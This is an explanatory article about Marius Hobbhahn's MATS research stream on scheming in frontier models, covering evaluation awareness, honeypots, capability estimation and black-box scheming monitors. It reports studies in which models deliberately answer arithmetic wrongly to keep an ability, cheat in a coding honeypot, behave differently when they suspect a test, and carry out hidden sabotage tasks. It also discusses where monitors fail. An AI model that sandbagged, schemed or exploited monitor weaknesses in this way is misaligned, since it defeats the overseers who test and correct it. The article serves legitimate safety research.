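# Marius Hobbhahn's MATS stream on deception and scheming in frontier models

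## What the stream is and what it set out to study

Marius Hobbhahn's stream at MATS is a series of small research groups that study experimentally whether AI language models deceive the people who build and use them, and how to detect such deception. MATS is a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors for ten to twelve weeks of full-time research. A stream is one mentor's group of scholars (now called "fellows") and projects within a cohort. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and according to its *Frequently asked questions* it now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Scholars receive $1,600 a week plus housing, and those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can get a funded extension of six or twelve months.

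Hobbhahn was a MATS scholar before he became a mentor there. He did a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen and worked at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. In winter 2022-23 he joined MATS, which then had 58 scholars, under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hubinger works on deceptive alignment, an older term for a model that has goals of its own and deceives people to reach them, but Hobbhahn's own posts from that time were about the internal workings of neural networks. Afterwards he co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for scheming and now also has teams for monitoring and governance. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he says on MATS's page *Marius Hobbhahn*. He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch each other work before committing. MATS uses the quote as a testimonial,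 so it should be treated with some caution, but his reason is specific enough to be believable.

### Scheming, deception and honest mistakes

Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) defines scheming as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Hobbhahn broke a near-identical definition into three parts: the model hides what it is doing, its goals differ from the ones its developers want it to have, and it pursues its own goals by acting in the world over time, beyond producing one bad answer. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which came out of joint work with Apollo, defines scheming more plainly as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda".

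Strategic deception is a wider category. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) uses the term for any systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, even if the attempt fails. A pathological liar who tells different people different things for no particular purpose doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that flatters its users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery.

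Suppose a model answers ten easy arithmetic questions and gets six wrong. If it can't do the arithmetic, that is an honest error. If it knows the answers but writes down wrong ones so that the examiner will underrate it, that is strategic deception. If it does this to secretly keep a mathematical ability that its developers plan to remove, it is also scheming, or at least doing so on a small scale.

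Apollo Research has run more or less this test. The model could find out from its surroundings that it would lose its ability in mathematics if it scored high, but nobody told it to care about that. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that models often reasoned that they wanted to keep the ability, and that some then planned exactly how many answers to get wrong so that the result would look natural. He added that the scheming he worries about most is longer and more coherent than this, and that in 2025 models weren't yet capable of it. A few months later, Apollo wrote that two of the limits it had been working around, models' poor grasp of their own situation and their short planning horizon, were disappearing.

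### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

Capability is what a model can do if someone pushes it, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Apollo's best-known early paper, from December 2024, mostly measured capability. The researchers gave a model a goal, told it that nothing else mattered, and checked whether it worked out that tricking people would serve the goal. The test was meant to show whether a model could do this reasoning at all, which Hobbhahn claimed earlier models could not. Many readers objected that the model had only done as it was told, which misses the test's purpose but does show why a capability result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The arithmetic test comes closer to measuring propensity because the model is given no goal. Hobbhahn admits that the line is blurry in practice, because researchers often have to nudge a model a little before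 it schemes at all.

The bigger problem is that a propensity test only works if the model believes that the situation is real. A driving examiner can find out whether someone is able to park, but not whether they speed on an empty road at night, because people drive differently with an examiner in the car. Once a model remarks that it is probably in a test, Hobbhahn said, "you can't trust the results anymore", because nobody knows whether it behaved well out of habit or because it guessed what the testers wanted. Capability tests aren't entirely safe either, since they assume that the model is trying.

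An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI supports this. They edited models' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. When they removed passages in which the model suspected a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages where there had been none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. So models misbehave less when they suspect a test, but they still do it fairly often. Tests of this kind can therefore still detect misbehaviour, though they probably underestimate how often it happens.

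### From three projects to one

The stream began with a broad range of topics. In summer 2024, when MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, Rauno Arike and Elizabeth Donoway worked on tests of how persistently language models pursue goals, according to MATS's page *Rauno Arike*. Another scholar, Sunishchal Dev, examined the quality of the datasets researchers use to test models, especially safety tests written by models, according to MATS's page *Sunishchal Dev*.

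For the winter 2024-25 cohort, which ran from 6 January to 14 March 2025, Hobbhahn offered three projects under *AI Evaluations* at MATS. The first was to demonstrate scheming without any explicit instruction to scheme, in a setting as close as possible to real use, such as an automated scientist doing machine-learning research. The second was to design honeypots, realistic scenarios that give a model an easy chance to misbehave so that researchers can see whether it does. A hypothetical example is an agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files) that comes across a password it has no business using while tidying a company's folders. The hard part, according to the call, is to find situations "that the model thinks are real". In the third project, some people proposed safety measures and others looked for weaknesses in them. Scholars could also bring their own proposal, but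 the bar was so high that Hobbhahn expected nobody to clear it.

Two of the three projects therefore depended on realism. Scholars in the stream also wrote about the soundness of tests, covering how to estimate capabilities and whether models recognise evaluations.

The stream then narrowed to monitoring agents for scheming. For the summer 2025 cohort, which ran from June through August, MATS listed a project called "Black Box Scheming Monitors", by Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper. A monitor is a second language model that reads an agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps on one task, and judges whether the agent was scheming. A black-box monitor has no access to the agent's internals. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe monitors that use only "externally observable inputs and outputs". A later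 group trained small models specifically as monitors in *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*. MATS's page *Apollo Research* describes plans for an automated contest in which two models are trained at the same time, one to scheme unnoticed and the other to catch it.

Monitors avoid part of the realism problem. A honeypot shows what a model does in an invented situation, while a monitor can read what an agent did in its actual work, so nobody has to fool the agent when the monitor is used. Realism is still a problem when researchers build and grade the monitor, because they need examples of scheming and clear real ones are scarce. Storf and colleagues generated theirs synthetically. A monitor that scores well on synthetic examples could still miss real scheming.

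### How the scholars work

Everyone in the stream now works on some part of black-box monitoring. MATS describes one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week as the norm, though the winter 2024-25 call for applications offered one to three hours, plus messages. Hobbhahn expects scholars to spend about 20% of their time on conceptual work, such as thinking about which environments to put an agent in, and 80% on building and running experiments. Much of the early work is generating data. He prefers scholars without side projects and looks for people who run many experiments in parallel without losing track of which next step matters most. Past scholars have called the stream "intense, but in a good way".

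The stream's publication goal has become more ambitious since its early days. The winter 2024-25 call asked for a blog post or some other publication. On the current page, the measure of the last two streams is their conference papers, one at ICML and one that Hobbhahn expected NeurIPS to accept. Both are leading machine-learning conferences. Ten weeks is a short time to produce a conference paper. The summer 2025 cohort held its closing symposium on 22 August, and the monitor paper came out the following March.

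Scholars publish unfinished work so that other people can criticise it early, when problems are much easier to fix than at conference review. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, which James, Rich and Simon posted after five weeks, set out their goals and datasets and asked for comments on how they labelled the data. The monitors in the post could read the agent's chain of thought, and one reader replied that such monitors barely count as black-box. The reader argued that a dangerous schemer might not write its plans down where a monitor can see them, so the case worth studying is the one where the monitor sees only actions. The finished paper restricts its monitors to what an outsider can observe. The scholars had already left that option open in the interim post, so the reader's comment may not have prompted this choice.

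This way of working suits questions that give quick feedback and a numerical result. Each cohort can also build on what the last one learned, which is hard to arrange when every scholar picks a new subject. But scholars who arrive with a different idea will have little room to pursue it, even though MATS generally describes a scholar's work as an independent project with guidance from a mentor.

The stream has also dropped some questions entirely. A separate Apollo stream under Alexander Meinke and Teun van der Weij now studies why a model would come to scheme, according to MATS's page *Apollo Research* on the "science of scheming". Work on propensity has largely moved there too. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists, under that stream, projects on how far models try to please whatever is grading them when their developers intended something else. Hobbhahn's scholars initially studied whether a model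 would misbehave when given the opportunity, but now mostly study whether anyone would notice.

### Two numbers for judging a monitor

The monitor papers report their results as AUROC and false-positive rate. As a simple example of both, suppose a monitor gives each of ten trajectories a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Four of the trajectories come from agents that were scheming, and six come from harmless agents.

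| Suspicion score | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|
| 95 | scheming |
| 80 | scheming |
| 70 | harmless |
| 60 | scheming |
| 40 | harmless |
| 30 | scheming |
| 25 | harmless |
| 20 | harmless |
| 10 | harmless |
| 5 | harmless |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen scheming case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Four scheming cases and six harmless ones make 24 pairs. The scheming cases with scores of 95 and 80 are each above all six harmless ones, the 60 is above five, and the 30 is above four. The scheming case therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.0.

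Anyone using the monitor has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. At a threshold of 50, the monitor catches three of the four schemers and flags one harmless case in six, a false-positive rate of about 17%. A threshold of 75 lowers the rate to zero but catches only two schemers. A threshold of 30 is needed to catch all four, but it flags two harmless cases in six, or 33%.

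Those rates would be unusable in practice, because nearly everything a working agent does is harmless. With 10,000 harmless trajectories and ten scheming ones, even a false-positive rate of 1% produces 100 false alarms, so if the monitor catches all ten scheming trajectories, ten out of every eleven alarms are false. A monitor should therefore be judged by how many scheming trajectories it catches at a very low false-positive rate. AUROC can hide this because it averages over every possible threshold. For example, a second monitor might rank three of the four scheming trajectories above all the harmless ones and the fourth below three harmless ones. It would also rank the scheming trajectory higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so its AUROC would be the same 0.875. But at a false-positive rate of zero, it would catch three scheming trajectories, while the first monitor catches two.

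## Are the tests sound? Capability estimates, forecasts and models that recognise a test

Before the stream settled on monitors, several of its scholars studied whether safety tests measure what their designers intend. The summer 2024 cohort worked on how to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed at a task it almost never completes, and how to predict future models' capabilities. The winter 2024-25 cohort worked on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

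### Estimating rare successes

Suppose an agent can copy itself to another server in one attempt out of a thousand. A lab that runs it a hundred times will probably see only failures, as it would with an agent that can't do this at all. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small probabilities with fewer runs, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined both. Three of its five authors were MATS scholars. An earlier version, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, names the summer 2024 cohort and its supervisors, Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo.

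The milestone method splits a task into subtasks, measures the agent's success rate on each one from a prepared starting point, and multiplies the rates. In an invented example, the agent finds a password half the time, gets past a login check one time in five, and copies a file without crashing the server one time in ten, so the estimate for the whole task is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10, or 1%. A few dozen runs per subtask are enough for a rough figure, while a direct estimate would take several hundred full attempts. In the other method, expert best-of-N, a human guides the agent, and the researchers use its guided performance to estimate how often it would succeed alone.

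Højmark and colleagues found that both methods reduce variance, so the estimate changes less from one batch of runs to the next. But both also introduce bias, which more runs don't remove.

The milestone estimate can be too low because it assumes that the agent has to take the planned route. Suppose that in 3% of full attempts the agent ignores the password and finds a backup copy of the file. Its real success rate is then about 4%, but the milestone method still gives 1%. The prepared starting points can also distort the estimate, because an agent that found the password itself would have seen the files around it, which might help with the next step.

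Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a case in which DeepMind gave two Gemini models a task with four milestones, with ten runs at each. Both models failed all forty runs, and DeepMind calculated an upper limit on the success rate of less than one in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would, by the same kind of calculation, support a limit of only about one in twelve. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore comes from multiplying across the milestones, and depends on the assumption that the agent has no other way to complete the task.

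### Forecasting benchmark scores

Two of the same scholars then tried to predict how good agents would become. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's release date alone. Apollo Research also lists this paper as summer 2024 work, although it came out in February 2025.

The forecast has two steps. It first predicts a model's Elo rating, a score that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from people's choices between two models' answers. It then predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

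rating = a × date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The first step is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. The scholars fitted this method and five others to older models and checked how well each predicted the performance of newer ones, using 38 models in total. The method they chose was the second most accurate, with a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points. The most accurate method needed results from many other benchmarks, which often don't exist for the newest models.

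Their main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and agents with simple tools and no special tuning would solve 54%. The difference shows how much a score depends on the effort testers put in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the scholars' simple setup, but 62% with the best public one.

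Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that reason at length before answering, but the higher forecast was slightly too high. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on the benchmark at the start of 2026, scored about 81%. The forecast was good for a method that uses only the date, but it is weaker evidence about ability than it seems. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores without any gain in ability, and faulty tests keep even a perfect agent below 100%, the level the scholars assumed agents could reach when they fitted their curve.

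Their forecast for RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, is harder to judge. They expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have fit the forecast.

### Do models know a test when they see one?

Neither of these papers dealt with whether a model behaves differently because it is in a test. Scholars in the next cohort took this up in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (Pimpale, Giles et al., 2025), an interim post from February 2025, written after only a few weeks at MATS. They wanted to build the honeypots that Hobbhahn had asked for and needed to know whether a model would mistake them for real situations, so they looked for a way to find out whether a model believes it is being tested.

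The researchers collected 198 samples, including benchmark questions, their own chats with Claude and full transcripts of agents at work. Three authors rated each sample from 0 (obviously a test) to 1 (obviously real use), and they treated the average as the truth. They then showed the samples to models and asked, in 162 wordings, whether each one was a test. Averaged over the wordings, the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 on chats and 0.8 on agent transcripts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

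As the scholars admitted, the human ratings were an unreliable standard. The raters' correlations with each other were only 0.38 to 0.60 on chats and 0.48 to 0.67 on agent transcripts, compared with about 0.9 between the two models. The post therefore shows only that models and three researchers find roughly the same things artificial, not that models can spot a test.

Tidiness was the main sign of a test. Real users make typos and change their minds halfway through, while test designers write neat questions with a single right answer and give files placeholder names. Requests that raised ethical problems also made a sample look less real, probably because so many safety benchmarks consist of them. Formal instructions made agent transcripts seem more real, apparently because the scholars had produced their "real" agent transcripts themselves, using a coding tool whose instructions happened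 to be formal.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, the full paper by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, came out in May 2025. It used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, a quarter each from chat tests, real chats, agent tests and real agent use. This time each transcript was labelled as a test or real use according to its source, so the result no longer depended on the researchers' impressions. Nine models judged each transcript, using five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison.

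The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports how well models distinguish tests from real use. The scores are AUROC, which here measures how often a model assigns a higher probability of being a test to an actual test than to a piece of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 0.83 overall.

| | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.77 | 0.81 |
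| Agent tasks | 0.95 | 0.996 |

The scores don't really support The Decoder's description of the models as much closer to humans on agent tasks than on chats. On agent tasks, the best model puts about 5% of pairs in the wrong order and humans about 0.4%. On chats, the error rates are 23% and 19%. Agent tasks are easier for both, perhaps because a long transcript contains more clues, but humans used those clues much better.

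Some of the models' success also came from recall. The strongest ones named the benchmark a transcript came from, such as SWE-bench. A model that remembers a famous public benchmark won't necessarily recognise a new, private one, and scheming tests are usually closer to the private kind.

All nine models were too quick to classify conversations as tests. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks tests above real conversations, so a model can score well while classifying most real conversations as tests. If a model suspects a test everywhere and is careful everywhere, its behaviour in tests is still a fair guide to its behaviour in use. Tests are misleading when a model suspects a test more strongly during tests than in use, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

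### Objections to asking the model

Asking a model whether it is in a test gives it a reason to think it is. The scholars noticed that models sometimes cited the question itself as evidence. In *EvalDetectBench*, a newer benchmark for the same ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain why AUROC only partly solves this problem. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so it stays the same if the question makes them all look equally more suspicious. But if the question casts more doubt on ambiguous real conversations than on obvious tests, the ranking changes and the score is wrong.

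In a comment on the post by Pimpale and colleagues, Fabien Roger described trying similar questions on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. He worried that a model asked at the end of a conversation might call the situation fake to excuse something it did earlier, so he put the original prompt into a separate request and had Claude Sonnet 4 classify it immediately, three times per prompt. The model answered "real" all three times for 94 of 100 random prompts, and Roger thought the other six might be internal tests.

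This is good evidence that the bias towards "test" isn't inevitable, since Roger used real work that outsiders can't get. But wording still mattered a great deal, as another of the scholars' questions, in which a supposed auditor asks for help finding fake conversations, produced far more false alarms on the same traffic. The check also covered only real traffic. Hobbhahn replied that he would like to see how the model classified Anthropic's internal tests, and without those results nobody can calculate how well it distinguishes tests from real use.

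Most researchers lack access to traffic like Anthropic's, so they have to use published conversations, which other models may have written. Li and colleagues measured the bias this creates by having six models each produce transcripts of real use and judge those of all the others. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, when it should have made no difference. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude models as the most real. A model can therefore get a good score partly by recognising a style of writing.

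Li and colleagues also criticise Needham and colleagues for choosing their five questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1 and then using them on every model. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on Li and colleagues' 746 new transcripts, down from 0.83 on the old set. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the transcripts and the method. A single score is therefore a poor measure of how aware a model is, although comparisons within one benchmark are still useful. Across the twelve models Li and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

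Even one model can give contradictory answers about the same transcript. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some coding and office tasks, and it almost always said that someone wanted practical work done. But when they asked where the same tasks came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are defensible, because the tasks come from benchmarks that consist of realistic work.

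The hardest objection to answer is that a model might lie. Evan Murphy, another commenter on the interim post, pointed out that a model able to recognise tests could also recognise a test of that ability, and do badly on purpose to avoid alarming anyone. Li and colleagues concede that neither they nor earlier researchers have checked whether models answer honestly.

Researchers can get around this by looking inside the model instead of asking it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that the signal remained after the researchers rewrote the prompts, which suggests that probes detect more than formatting. But outsiders can't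 use probes on the leading commercial models, because their internals are secret.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Needham and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests, but their scores don't show whether recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* makes the same distinction, noting that a model's ability to detect a test can differ considerably from its tendency to change its behaviour. Apollo's experiments with edited reasoning did find that suspicion changes behaviour, but a model that comes to suspect a test on its own may also make guesses about what the testers want.

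Those other guesses seem to matter more. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, in which an agent meets a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well only while someone is checking. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. An agent might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite the warning.

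Needham and colleagues also asked models what a test was for, and the results matter more now than they seemed to in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer 84% of the time without a hint that it was looking at a test, and 93% of the time with one. When it had to describe the purpose in its own words, without a hint, it was right nearly half the time. If a model's guess about the purpose is what changes its behaviour, then its ability to guess correctly deserves at least as much attention as its ability to tell tests from real use.

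A newer model may be more sensitive to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice began a coding honeypot with a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. A version that mentioned only a benchmark would help to separate the two effects.

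### What testers have found since

By 2026 government testers were measuring evaluation awareness in models before release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it. But the model mentioned suspecting a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so anyone relying on those mentions would have missed nearly all of its ability. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another new model, warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models, which had shown almost no evaluation awareness a few months earlier, were close to American ones by June.

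UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 openly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Without a comparison with real use, this figure can't show whether the model recognises tests or suspects them everywhere. Beam's developers compared how often their model talked about tests in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

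AISI is concerned about more than tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers can build tests from real use, a remedy the scholars lacked. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations, removes details that would identify the users, keeps the opening and has the new model continue from there. This makes the situation realistic, but some traces of the original model remain. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite the ends of published conversations, up to the last nine messages, judges still found conversations that had started with Claude more realistic than the rest. Only a company with many private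 conversations can use the method on a large scale, which excludes most independent testers, including scholars on a ten-week fellowship.

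## Detecting scheming from what an agent does

Since summer 2025, the stream's scholars have built monitors that distinguish scheming from honest work far better than chance, but in the main tests, researchers had told the scheming agents to misbehave.

### A first attempt in five weeks

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* (July 2025) uses two definitions of scheming. The strict one resembles Apollo's, while the "lite" one also covers reward hacking, in which an agent knowingly exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. The scholars built their monitors around the lite definition because they knew of no public dataset of strict scheming.

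Their training data came from ControlArena, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that runs agents in sealed-off computer environments. Some agents had a hidden instruction to sabotage their task. The instruction alone didn't reliably show which agents were scheming, because some refused it and some agents without it cheated anyway. The scholars therefore had language models search for wrong labels and decided the doubtful cases themselves. The final dataset was half scheming and half honest.

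The scholars "trained" the monitor only by choosing its instructions. They wrote nine prompts, compared them using GPT-4.1, and merged the best parts of the top three into a new one. They then tried the top three and the merged prompt with three models. The best of the twelve combinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the merged prompt, reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking a scheming case above a harmless one) of 99.3%. Because they picked the winner on that same data, its 93.9% on a different set is more informative. In that set, the agents had cheated on SWE-bench problems rather than committed sabotage.

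The search for a better prompt raised the monitor's score by only 0.4 points. When a commenter asked how an untrained monitor would do, the scholars answered that their first prompt had scored 93.5% on the same test.

A commenter named Rauno made the main criticism, which was that the test was somewhat circular. Language models had helped to decide which test trajectories counted as scheming, so a monitor built on a language model would tend to agree with those labels even if they were wrong. The scholars replied that each labelling prompt was written to detect one specific behaviour and included knowledge of the task that the monitor lacked. This made Rauno "somewhat less concerned".

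The scholars also tried to estimate the size of the problem. They calculated that if 4% of the labels are wrong and the monitor spots 60% of those, correcting the labels it spots would inflate its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. The inflation could actually be 1.6 points, because the wrong labels it misses make up 1.6% of the data, and its agreement with them counts as correct. That is still small, but the 4% and 60% are hypothetical, and nobody had measured how many labels were wrong.

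Another commenter objected that the lite definition was too broad. The commenter argued that a programmer who fakes a test result out of laziness is a different problem from one who plants a backdoor, and that a monitor that flags both will make the serious cases hard to find. The scholars defended the lite definition as a stopgap until they had better data.

### Does reading the chain of thought count?

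The monitors could also read the agent's chain of thought, except where the developer hid it, as OpenAI did with o3. Julian, the reader who doubted that this was black-box monitoring, granted that the monitors had no access to a model's weights but thought that reading its reasoning went against the spirit of the term. Rauno disagreed about the priority, believing that researchers had neglected chain-of-thought monitoring compared with monitoring of actions alone, and that monitors would probably have readable reasoning for at least a couple more years.

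The scholars replied that they hadn't committed to either approach and were already running experiments on actions alone. They said that models might soon reason without writing anything down, but that a model only just capable of scheming might need to write out its plan to scheme. They also edited the post to clarify what the monitors can access.

A monitor that works from actions alone will keep working if readable reasoning disappears, while one that depends on the reasoning may not. Both later papers use actions alone. But Storf and colleagues found that access to the chain of thought improved detection in some cases, so they recommend adding it where the reasoning can be trusted.

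### The cost of false alarms

Feedback on the early work also changed how the scholars evaluate monitors. They heard that AI companies can't use a monitor unless its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is very low. False alarms take up reviewers' time because, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, companies already run monitors over the transcripts of agents they use internally and have people examine whatever the monitors flag.

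Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories, of which 100 involve scheming. Its monitor catches 80% of the scheming and flags 5% of the other trajectories. That gives 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900). If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, to find 80 cases.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
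|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The stream's datasets are half scheming and half honest. The monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would look excellent on them, because 94% of its alarms would be true. The table also overstates the monitor's performance, because it keeps the number of schemers caught at 80 even as false alarms fall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 language models as monitors, found a consistent trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms.

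Storf and colleagues therefore switched to partial AUROC, which counts only false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. They rescaled it so that a perfect monitor gets 1.0 and a random one 0.1. A score of 0.85 means the monitor catches 85% of the scheming on average across that range.

This is better than ordinary AUROC, but 20% is still a high limit. In the example, a 20% rate would mean almost 20,000 false alarms, and rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range the measure covers. The scholars call the limit pragmatic. They tried a measure that puts more weight on the lowest rates and found it too noisy. Their test set has 3,750 harmless trajectories, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be about four of them. A company that wanted to run a monitor at 0.1% would first have to test it on far more harmless trajectories.

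### Learning from invented schemers

Because real examples of scheming are scarce, researchers have to make their own. They can tell agents to scheme in a working computer environment, but such environments take a lot of work to build, and people can think of only so many ways for an AI to misbehave. Language models can write far more varied examples with little effort, though these may contain signs that they are made up. Storf and colleagues therefore chose their monitors using synthetic trajectories written by language models, then tested them on more realistic ones.

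The word "constitutional" in their title refers to a written definition of scheming from which models generate the examples. The scholars built two systems to generate them. In STRIDE, one model writes a whole trajectory at once, a second model judges how realistic it looks, and the first rewrites it until it passes. In Gloom, one model plays the agent while another simulates the computer it works on. Each system supplied 1,000 trajectories, half of which contained scheming. The scholars chose this sample size after finding that larger samples hardly changed the ranking of the monitors.

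They also dealt with much of the circularity that Rauno had criticised. The model that checked the synthetic labels knew what the simulated agent was supposed to do and only had to confirm that this had happened, while the monitor had to work out what the agent was doing without that information. The test set contained 7,500 trajectories from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five ControlArena environments. The scholars gave the agents an ordinary task, and in half of the final sample they added a secret harmful one. They then used a program instead of a language model to check whether the agent had completed the secret task. The secret tasks were all clearly harmful, which also answers the complaint about laziness.

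About 49% of the agents with a secret task didn't complete it. The scholars threw those runs out to keep the labels reliable, because they couldn't tell an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the instruction. The results therefore apply only to successful scheming, though a company would presumably want to hear about failed attempts too.

The scholars tried 15 prompts, 12 written by language models and 3 by the scholars themselves, with each of three models as the monitor. The combination of prompt and model that did best on Gloom scored 0.853 on the realistic test, and the one that did best on STRIDE scored 0.866. Monitors that did well on the synthetic data generally did well on the realistic data too, so the synthetic schemers have something in common with agents that carry out harmful tasks in a working environment.

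The answer format made a large difference in a side experiment on synthetic data with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a score from 1 to 10 gave a partial AUROC of 0.905, while asking for a yes or no gave 0.27. A yes-or-no answer doesn't separate a strong suspicion from a weak one, so nobody can tighten the threshold to reduce false alarms.

### Why more effort stopped helping

Storf and colleagues then tried to improve on the best of the 15 prompts. They reviewed the monitor's mistakes and rewrote the instructions by hand, for up to three rounds, and also ran two programs that rewrite prompts automatically. Rewriting helped when it started from a bare one-line prompt, but when it started from the best existing prompt, it mostly did nothing or made the monitor worse on the realistic test, because the changes fitted quirks of the synthetic data. The one exception was rewriting by hand on STRIDE,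 which produced a statistically significant gain.

Unrealistic synthetic data is probably not the main obstacle to better monitors. The scholars chose and refined a monitor on 1,000 trajectories from ControlArena itself, which they had kept out of the test, and it scored 0.81, no better than the monitors they had chosen on synthetic examples. However, they used only some of the environments and a single round of rewriting.

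Prompting could also be the problem, since a new instruction changes how the monitor reads every trajectory and can fix one error while causing another. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights using examples, allows more local changes. The scholars tried it on an open model, Kimi K2.6, because the companies behind the leading models refused to fine-tune on data about scheming. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised Kimi's score by 0.19 over the untuned baseline, and neither fine-tuning nor any other method added a significant improvement. They tried only one fine-tuning setup, so another might work better.

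The scholars suggest that the plateau may reflect a broader limit of black-box monitoring, in that an agent's actions may not contain enough information. Their next paper is evidence against the strong version of this idea. In its tests, newer models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the monitors that had reached the plateau, while reading the same actions. The actions therefore contained information that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed, and much of the plateau probably came from the monitors' limited ability.

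### Teaching a smaller model to judge

Better models cost more, which matters if a company wants to monitor everything its agents do. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*, from May 2026, describes a way to train small open models as monitors. Hobbhahn expected NeurIPS to accept the paper, but MATS's entry for it doesn't list a conference, so the acceptance is unconfirmed.

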